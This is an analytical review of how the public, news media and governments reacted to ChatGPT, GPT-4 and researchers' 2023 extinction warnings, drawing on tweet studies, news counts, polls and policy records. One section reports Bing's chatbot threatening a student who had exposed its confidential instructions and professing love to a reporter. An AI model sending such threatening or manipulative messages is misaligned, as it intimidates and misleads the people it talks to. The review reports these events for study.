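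### Who was talking, and in what mood

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between its release and 1 February 2023, from 1.6 million users. They used a later OpenAI model to classify each tweet's attitude to the chatbot, and 87 percent of its labels were correct in a manual check. About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral and 31 percent positive, which leaves about 18 percent negative. A fifth of the users joined in during the first 12 days. The number of tweets fell in mid-December and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment and of a paid version of ChatGPT.

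The researchers also inferred people's occupations from their profiles. Those whose jobs required more programming tended to join the discussion early, and those whose jobs required more mathematics were more positive. People whose jobs involved a lot of writing joined later and were less positive. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Many writers, editors and art directors responded angrily, objecting on ethical and artistic grounds and fearing that such tools would devalue creative work.

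The discussion grew more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptics joining late, rather than to early enthusiasts changing their minds. Later arrivals were less positive on average, but the comparison uses a single average score for each user, so it cannot rule out that some early users also became less positive.

This is good evidence about the first reaction of people who were interested enough to tweet. It is much weaker evidence about their views on AI risk, since a tweet could be negative because ChatGPT had made a silly mistake or because the writer expected to lose work to it. The sample contains only tweets about ChatGPT, so it provides no earlier baseline for measuring a rise in attention to AI.

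### How far searches and news coverage rose

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* does have such a baseline. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that did not charge readers. The articles came from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract says tenfold, which its own counts do not support.)

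The increase was especially large at outlets that had published little about AI. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection came from before the release, and coverage at the five Indian sites grew about tenfold. At most of the outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. The rest did not, so the new interest extended beyond one product. Articles also mentioned AI an average of 11.8 times, up from 8.8 before the release.

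Ryazanov and colleagues plotted Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" from October 2021 to October 2023, and found that interest surged immediately after ChatGPT's launch to levels "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the preceding year. The data don't support wording that strong. Google's figures are only relative, and searches for "ChatGPT" necessarily started from nothing, so the timing of the surge is more informative than its size.

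Two features of the news data probably make ChatGPT's effect look larger than it was. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, although they doubted that this mattered much. Their second period also runs to 31 May 2023, so it includes coverage of AI researchers' open letters that spring. Even so, ChatGPT caused a salience shock, because the rise began around the end of November, months before the letters.

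### What the coverage was about

Much of the early coverage concerned schools, jobs and business. *The Atlantic* announced that the college essay was dead. *The New York Times* reported that Google's chief executive had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. An executive at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, predicted that ChatGPT would be the most powerful misinformation tool the internet had ever had. The *New York Post* did cover extinction, running a headline in which scientists warned that rogue AI "could kill everyone".

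Several of these examples come from *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Grady and Castro, who wrote for a think tank that opposed new rules for generative AI. They compared the reaction with old fears about novels, recorded music and the cinema. They chose headlines that looked like panic, so their list shows that alarming stories existed but not how common they were.

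Ryazanov and colleagues measured this by using software to label the "frames" in every sentence about AI. A frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind. The verb "warn", for example, evokes the Warning frame. The researchers picked out 19 frames related to danger, including Warning, Weapon, Theft and Catastrophe. These rose from 1.76 percent of all frames before ChatGPT's release to 2.19 percent afterwards, and the share of Warning frames tripled.

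That is a modest change in the mix, but readers would have noticed a much bigger change, because the number of danger frames rose from 861 to 8,146. If the mix had stayed the same, the growth in coverage alone would have raised the number to about 6,500. Roughly four fifths of the increase in danger frames therefore came from the overall growth in AI coverage.

Two of the researchers then each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. The table gives both readers' counts as a range.

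| What the sentence was about | Before, of 200 | After, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of danger, all kinds | 62–70 | 128–135 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26–32 | 56–61 |
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| Crime and cheating | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Specific reported cases | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| AI in a positive role, such as reducing a danger | 56–58 | 29–35 |

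Before ChatGPT, sentences about AI and danger presented AI as the remedy almost as often as the threat. Afterwards, they presented it as the threat about four times as often as the remedy. Mentions of extinction or danger to humanity rose from about 11 percent of danger-related sentences to about 17 percent. But other worries grew faster, so the share of these extreme risks among sentences presenting AI as a threat fell from about a third to about a quarter.

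Extreme risk made up a much smaller share of the coverage as a whole. Even if every danger frame had appeared in a different sentence, fewer than a fifth of the roughly 43,000 sentences about AI in the later period would have mentioned danger, and about 3 percent would have concerned extinction or danger to humanity. Some of the vague references to "AI risks" may have meant the same thing, but counting all of them would only raise the figure to about 9 percent. These rough calculations would miss any sentence about extinction that used none of the danger words. AGI was also rarely mentioned, appearing in about 1.9 percent of articles both before and after the release. The figures for the later period include the weeks after the open letters, so the share for the first four months was probably lower.

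Smaller studies of particular newspapers found a similar mix. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) examined articles published in *The Economist* and the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* up to 20 May 2023. Of the 55 that mentioned ChatGPT and touched on education, 27 dwelt on the chatbot's overwhelming abilities, 18 on job losses, and 19 on "vulnerability, fear, and existential risk". An article could count under more than one heading. The last heading combines extinction with more ordinary worries, so at most 19 articles dwelt on extreme risk.

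Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, distinguished between short-term and long-term worries about AI in Swedish opinion pieces. They searched the leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, discarded articles that only mentioned AI in passing, and read the remaining 74. Thirty-one argued about short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, 11 argued about long-term or existential risks, and 32 did not argue about risk. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, with the greatest increase in those about short-term risks.

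University researchers wrote 31 of the Swedish pieces and politicians wrote 14. None of the politicians or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles that did. With so few articles, one prolific author can noticeably change the result. Still, the pattern suggests that attention doesn't turn directly into political concern, since Swedish newspapers were full of AI for months and the politicians who wrote about it mostly left risk out.

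### Bing's threatening messages

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing for a limited group of testers. Some soon published conversations in which it produced hostile or emotional messages. It told a student who had revealed its confidential instructions that he was a threat to its security, and it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Microsoft had not intended these responses, and within days it limited the length of conversations.

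This was a small event of the kind forecasters had predicted. A product from one of the world's largest companies had visibly behaved in ways the company didn't intend, and the damage was mostly to the company's reputation. The forecaster who gave separate odds for accidents of different sizes had put the chance of one about this serious at 95 percent.

*Time* reported that Bing was threatening users and that this was "No Laughing Matter", and the *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, warned of an attack by a "psycho chatbot". Grady and Castro objected that users had nudged the chatbots into sending such messages, and that a language model repeats patterns from its training text without conscious thought. They have a point about consciousness, but the forecast required only that people see an AI product do something its makers did not want.

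It is hard to tell how much attention the threats drew by themselves. The Twitter sample ends just before Bing's chatbot appeared, and the news study compares whole half-years. The best evidence is the table above, in which specific reported cases of every kind account for only 7 to 11 of the 200 later sentences about danger. Some sentences about Bing may have gone into another category, but incidents were clearly a small part of the coverage of danger. Journalists were already writing about chatbots every day because of ChatGPT, so the threats had a ready audience. The attention they got is therefore weak evidence that a minor accident can attract a large audience when no popular product has already drawn interest to the subject.

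People worried about extinction also did not need the threats as a reason to speak up. On 18 February, while the Bing story was fresh, the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an opinion piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Bruinsma and colleagues summarise its argument as being that development was going too fast and that systems such as ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI. Six days later the same newspaper ran a piece whose title said that scaremongering about AI was hiding the real problems.

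A more serious report that spring was about a man who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Grady and Castro thought the coverage wrongly implied that the chatbot had caused his death. If the chatbot did contribute, his death was an AI accident, but there is no sign in the news data that accidents came to dominate the discussion.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, at first mainly to people who paid for ChatGPT. It was a much larger technical advance than ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated US bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom tenth. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along.

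The surge in searches had therefore begun three and a half months before GPT-4's release, with a weaker model. No search or news series isolates the effect of that release, but the order of events shows that public attention did not simply follow technical progress. ChatGPT's free web page had attracted many people to abilities that were already months old.

By then politicians had also taken notice, though they did not always understand the technology. Chris Murphy, a United States senator, wrote that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry though nobody had programmed it to, and that "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Grady and Castro replied that ChatGPT had not decided to learn anything and was repeating what people had written about chemistry. Jobs remained a more common subject. *Vice* reported in a headline that OpenAI research had found that GPT would affect 80 percent of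 American workers' jobs. The research had actually estimated that about 80 percent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than it for six months.

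## Researchers' public warnings, March to June 2023

Between late March and the end of May 2023, several of the best-known people in AI warned publicly that the technology might endanger humanity. Their warnings were testimony triggers, meaning that they made news because of who gave them. No accident had prompted them. Most of these people said recent AI systems had changed their minds, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 led to some of the warnings as well as to the public's interest in them.

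### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

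The proposed pause was far short of a ban on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that it would not stop all research or affect products already on sale. The reasons for the pause were mixed. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and automate all the jobs, and whether they should build minds that might replace them or risk losing control of civilisation.

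The letter used GPT-4 both as the threshold for the pause and as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers who had tested an early version, both published in the previous two weeks.

The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, his research institute. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but anyone could add a name online, so the total is less informative than the list of researchers.

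Aguirre (2024) recalled in *The Pause Letter* that the open letter had made headlines around the world. He was writing for the institute that published it, but other records support him. CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, lists in its *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* the interviews its researchers gave to several BBC programmes and *The Irish Times*. The discussion had begun before the letter. Bruinsma and colleagues point to a *New York Times* column of 12 March in which Ezra Klein reported that many AI experts feared for humanity's future.

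No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. A group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI law replied with their own letter. They agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a summit.

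### Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2017 that there was no fire alarm for AGI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *TIME* on 29 March that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of AI chips, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

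The next day a Fox News reporter read Yudkowsky's prediction to the White House press secretary, and people in the briefing room laughed. The press secretary answered that the government already had a process under way to deal with AI's risks and opportunities.

Yudkowsky had held roughly these views for many years before ChatGPT, but until 2023 his readers were mostly people already interested in the subject. The release of ChatGPT probably made a mass-market magazine willing to publish his case for an international ban.

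### Why Hinton and Bengio spoke when they did

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google after a decade. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors publicly before he left.

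Hinton told the newspaper that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so. In other interviews that week he explained why. He had spent decades trying to make computer models more like the brain because he assumed the brain was better at learning. GPT-4 made him doubt this. By his estimate it had at most a trillion connections, about a hundredth as many as a human brain, yet it knew far more than any one person. Thousands of copies of a digital model can also each study something different and pass it on to all the others at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words.

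Hinton also drew on PaLM, a language model inside Google that the public could not try. It could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long considered a test of whether a machine understood anything. His other concern was competition. He thought Google had been careful with its chatbots until Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and threatened Google's search business, and that the companies were now in a race that might be impossible to stop.

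Geoffrey Hinton warned about misinformation as well as extinction. He expected false pictures and text to leave people unable to tell what was true, and *The Guardian* put misinformation in its headline. Within days he told the same newspaper that the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Musk had all asked for his help.

In April, Bengio wrote on his website that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that progress had sped up unexpectedly. Chatbots could now talk well enough to pass for a person.

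In an essay of 22 May, Yoshua Bengio described how a "rogue" AI might arise. He argued that if the brain is a biological machine, engineers can in principle build a machine just as intelligent. Because computers exchange information much faster than people do, that machine would soon be more capable than its makers. Somebody might then deliberately give it a destructive goal, or it might pursue an innocent goal by harmful means that nobody had thought to forbid. At the end of the month he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

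By their own accounts, Hinton and Bengio spoke out largely because AI systems had turned out to be much more capable than they expected. Neither mentioned an accident. But LeCun had seen the same systems and thought the fear of extinction was badly mistaken. ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore explain the timing of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings better than they explain why some researchers were worried and others were not.

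It is harder to say whether the researchers' warnings depended on a popular product or only a capable one. Most of Hinton's reasons would still have applied if OpenAI had kept its models private. He might have reached the same conclusion without ChatGPT, but there would have been less of a race to criticize, and probably fewer reporters would have contacted him.

### One sentence on extinction

In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

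The statement contained no request for a pause, a law or any other specific action, so company heads could sign it without promising to change anything, and researchers who thought the pause letter was foolish could sign it too. CAIS said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement made it much less embarrassing to talk about extinction, but it could not be the fire alarm Yudkowsky had in mind, because it did not establish that AGI was close.

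Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judge that this warning got more attention than any other attempt to tell the public about AI risk. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023. The day after the warning, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. The White House press secretary called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to come first. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky's prediction had been met with laughter. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to judge such risks, notes that the question of extinction soon reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

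### Whether the public became more worried

The best survey series on general concern about AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The figures are percentages.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
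| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 question began by explaining what AI programs do, so that year's result is not strictly comparable with later ones. Concern had barely changed by the December 2022 survey, which took place two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot already had more than a million users. Concern then rose 14 points in under eight months and has stayed within two points of that level for three years.

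The two surveys before and after the rise are too far apart to show what caused it. Bing's threats, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement all came between them, as did months of people using the chatbot at work or hearing that their children used it for homework. But Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* rules out the simple explanation that more people had merely heard of AI. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 31 to 47 percent among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39 to 58 percent among those who had heard a little.

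Pew's question also covers any worry about AI, and by 2026 much of that worry was about work. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern was still rising among young adults, though the national figure for concern had hardly changed.

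Fewer polls asked about extinction, and hardly any repeated a question. Monmouth University (2023) asked in January, before any of the letters. YouGov (2023) asked in early April, soon after the pause letter, and Rethink Priorities ran a poll on 14 April partly to check YouGov's results. Reuters/Ipsos ran a poll in mid-May, after Hinton's departure but before the CAIS statement, according to the magazine Reason. In July, YouGov put the CAIS statement itself to American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

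| Date in 2023 | Pollster and sample of Americans | What people were responding to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Monmouth University, 805 adults | Worried at least somewhat that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
| 3 April | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| 14 April | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
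| Mid-May | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% |
| July | AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | Agree with the CAIS statement | 70% |
| 20 November | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Same question as in April | 43% |

The table isn't evidence of a trend. The 22 and 46 percent figures come from polls taken 11 days apart, so the results clearly depend heavily on the question asked. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, and can call it a priority without expecting it to happen.

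Only two comparisons use roughly the same question both times. Monmouth's figure rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent before any of the 2023 letters. ChatGPT may have caused the rise, but anything else in those eight years could equally have done so. YouGov's figure was 46 percent in April and 43 percent in November, with Hinton's departure, the CAIS statement and an international summit on AI safety in between. The three-point fall may be noise, but if the later warnings had made many more Americans fear extinction, the figure should have risen.

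YouGov had not asked the extinction question before the pause letter, so the letter's effect on the answers is unknown. In the first April poll, the question came just after one about the pause that quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened some respondents. But YouGov ran a second poll later in April with several changes to the questions, and 46 percent were again concerned.

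The pause question shows how wording can produce support. YouGov (2023) told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and gave the leaders' reason but no opposing argument, before asking for a view. Sixty-nine percent were in favour. This shows that most Americans accepted the idea when they heard who backed it, but it is weak evidence that they had wanted a pause beforehand.

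Two polls gave opposite impressions of whether people expected AI to do more harm than good. In Monmouth's poll, according to a list of surveys by AI Impacts, 41 percent of respondents expected more harm and only 9 percent expected more good. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that people generally expected more good than harm. The AI Impacts list also includes a 2022 survey in which 82 percent wanted AI regulated, so the letters cannot have created that demand.

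Concern crossed party lines. In a YouGov survey reported by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023), 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. But AI was not a pressing worry for most people. In the Rethink Priorities poll, according to Wilson, who promotes public outreach on AI risk, 67 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72 percent worried about AI little or not at all. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five Western countries, described by Trippenbach and colleagues, AI still ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

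### Tests of whether a warning changes minds

None of these polls interviewed the same people just before and just after a warning. Experiments can come closer to this, but none of the three below isolates the effect of famous experts.

Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. One described experts' views, including the pause letter and its best-known signatories. Overall, 79 percent said the reading had made them more concerned. The differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance, so citing experts did not clearly work better or worse than giving an explanation or telling a story. The study had no control group that read something unrelated, 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and people may say a text affected them because they think the researcher hopes it did.

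Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares, who had doubted in 2022 that governments would learn from an AI accident, argued that advanced AI was likely to kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the risk rose from about 51 to 57 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the public, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the people running the survey. The results suggest that an hour of argument can persuade newcomers, but people who read only a headline get much less exposure to the argument.

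The strongest evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*.

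The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. Alarming coverage can therefore raise concern a little, at least for a few minutes. The study did not compare the same warning with and without an expert behind it, so it doesn't show whether Hinton's name on a warning adds to the effect.

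### Whether extinction talk was hype or a distraction

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days the four published a reply through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They objected that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from harms already happening. They wanted companies to be held accountable for exploited workers, data taken without permission, and the spread of false material.

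More critics spoke up after the CAIS statement. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and replies that a very large danger deserves attention even if its probability is low. A commentary in Flux asked why the people who built AI and profited from it were leading the campaign about extinction. It suggested that discussing a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing a present harm.

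The suspicion about motives fits the CAIS statement fairly well, since company heads signed it and it committed them to nothing. It fits the pause letter less well, because a pause would have stopped the leading laboratories' most valuable work, though Musk, who had registered a new AI company that same month, might have gained from a delay to his rivals. Hinton gave up his job before speaking, and Bengio was a university professor. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

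The distraction claim is easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test it. If extinction headlines distracted people, those who read them should have rated present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as less serious. One sign of this appeared in the second experiment, where those readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe.

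The online experiment with headlines is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. But Gebru and her colleagues were also concerned about companies and lawmakers, who have limited time and choose which problems to work on, and the experiment can't show whether talk of extinction distracts them from other dangers. The news counts by Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that extinction did not crowd out other dangers in the press, since coverage of those dangers grew faster.

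Trippenbach and colleagues also criticise the warnings, but they take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation. Using Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025, they find "little strong evidence" that prominent warnings increased public interest in the risk. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low apart from a peak around the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, and rose when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

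Google's figures are relative, however, so one very popular search can make every other search on the same chart look close to zero. Also, people who favour a law rarely search for it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict whether anyone will campaign.

They also tested messages directly in October 2025, showing 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from 18 and asking which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The test measured which messages people preferred, not what they later did, and it came too late to show how people had reacted in May 2023. Still, the results fit the polls, in which many people agree that extinction is a concern but few seem to think about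 it much.

Weak public engagement would matter less if the warnings influenced officials directly. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters pay little attention to an issue, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. A prime minister had responded to the CAIS statement within a day.

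## What governments and companies did, 2023 to early 2025

By May 2023 governments had both ChatGPT and a series of expert warnings to respond to. Judging by officials' statements at the time, the White House responded mainly to the chatbot, and the British government more to the warnings. In the European Union, ChatGPT led negotiators to change a law they were already writing. Companies responded mostly by building rival products and raising money for them.

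### The White House

In early April 2023 President Joe Biden watched an aide type requests into ChatGPT in the Oval Office. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* reports that the aide asked for a summary of a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware, and then for a Bruce Springsteen song about it. Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, recalled in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) that Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use the chatbot, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. When someone asked him around that time whether AI was dangerous, Biden said, "It remains to be seen. Could be", according to Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address the risks* (2023).

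His staff had already started to treat AI as urgent. Diamond writes that interest in ChatGPT moved the subject "from the margins to a central priority", and that senior officials were meeting about it two or three times a week. A member of the government's AI advisory committee spoke of a "wake-up call". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the White House science office until 2022, said ChatGPT had given the general public a fear that specialists already had. But some of the speed may have come from a change of staff. Several people credited Jeff Zients, who became Biden's chief of staff in February and took charge of the work.

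On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House summary (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. It does not mention extinction, although Hinton's departure from Google had been in the news for three days. The accompanying measures were mild. They included $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, a promise of guidance for federal agencies, and an agreement by the companies to let hackers test their systems at a conference in August (O'Brien and Boak, 2023, *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google and Microsoft*).

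In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to let outsiders test new systems before release, develop watermarks for AI output, and protect their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. The government had no way to punish a company that broke its promise.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further, using the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to make developers of the most powerful systems tell the government about them and share safety test results. It also covered privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and workers' rights. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. That overstated the order, which required reports but gave no official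 the power to block a release.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, what had moved the president. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard software copy a voice from three seconds of recording. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed joked that if Biden hadn't been worried before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film cannot have started the process, because it came out in July and officials had told Diamond in June that executive orders were on the way. When he signed the order, Biden talked at length about voice cloning and did not mention extinction, so voice cloning probably mattered more than the film.

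The White House was therefore responding mostly to demonstrations of what AI could do and to Biden's view that the government had acted too late on social media. Zients said the president had told him they could not "move at a normal government pace". Experts may still have influenced the details. The order required companies to report large computing clusters, which the pause letter had asked governments to track.

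Officials also had earlier work to draw on. The White House had published a 73-page *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and the government's standards agency had finished a guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. Both were voluntary. This fits Kingdon's point that a policy window is most useful to people who already have a proposal, and it helps explain why the executive order issued after ChatGPT's release covered biased algorithms in housing and hiring so extensively.

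### Congress

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, then said that "a year ago we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness.

In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Blumenthal called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. Sam Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Several senators regretted failing to regulate social media, but Dick Durbin warned that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

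Durbin's warning proved accurate. At another hearing that September, Blumenthal presented a legislative framework he had written with Hawley. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation", he said (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Fifteen months later, Shivaram still expected any major law to take a lot more time (*Biden's legacy on AI policy*, 2024).

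Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2024* counts 181 bills related to AI proposed in Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Hardly any became law. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175 over the same period. State legislatures passed more laws than Congress, with the 2025 edition counting 131 related to AI in 2024, up from 49 the year before. Many were on narrow subjects such as deepfakes. These figures measure little beyond attention to AI, since a bill to fund AI research adds as much to the total as a bill to restrict it.

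### Britain

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI law and no new regulator. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023) describes the taskforce's work as both improving public services and advancing approaches to safety. By September the taskforce was working mainly on safety and had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

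Rishi Sunak changed his emphasis in those months. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement with the government listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people who knew about the meeting, that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That must be the CAIS statement, which was not published until 30 May. Either Sunak had heard about it early or the sources confused two occasions. Either way, his government was discussing existential threats six days before the CAIS statement was published, so its publication cannot have started the change. The pause letter and Hinton's warnings are more likely causes.

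By October Sunak was using the statement to justify his policy. Announcing an AI Safety Institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted it in full and said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks. No other measure in this period has a clearer link to a testimony trigger than the institute. He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

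In the speech, Sunak also argued that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. He promised £100 million to speed up the use of AI in medicine, as much as the taskforce's whole budget, and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

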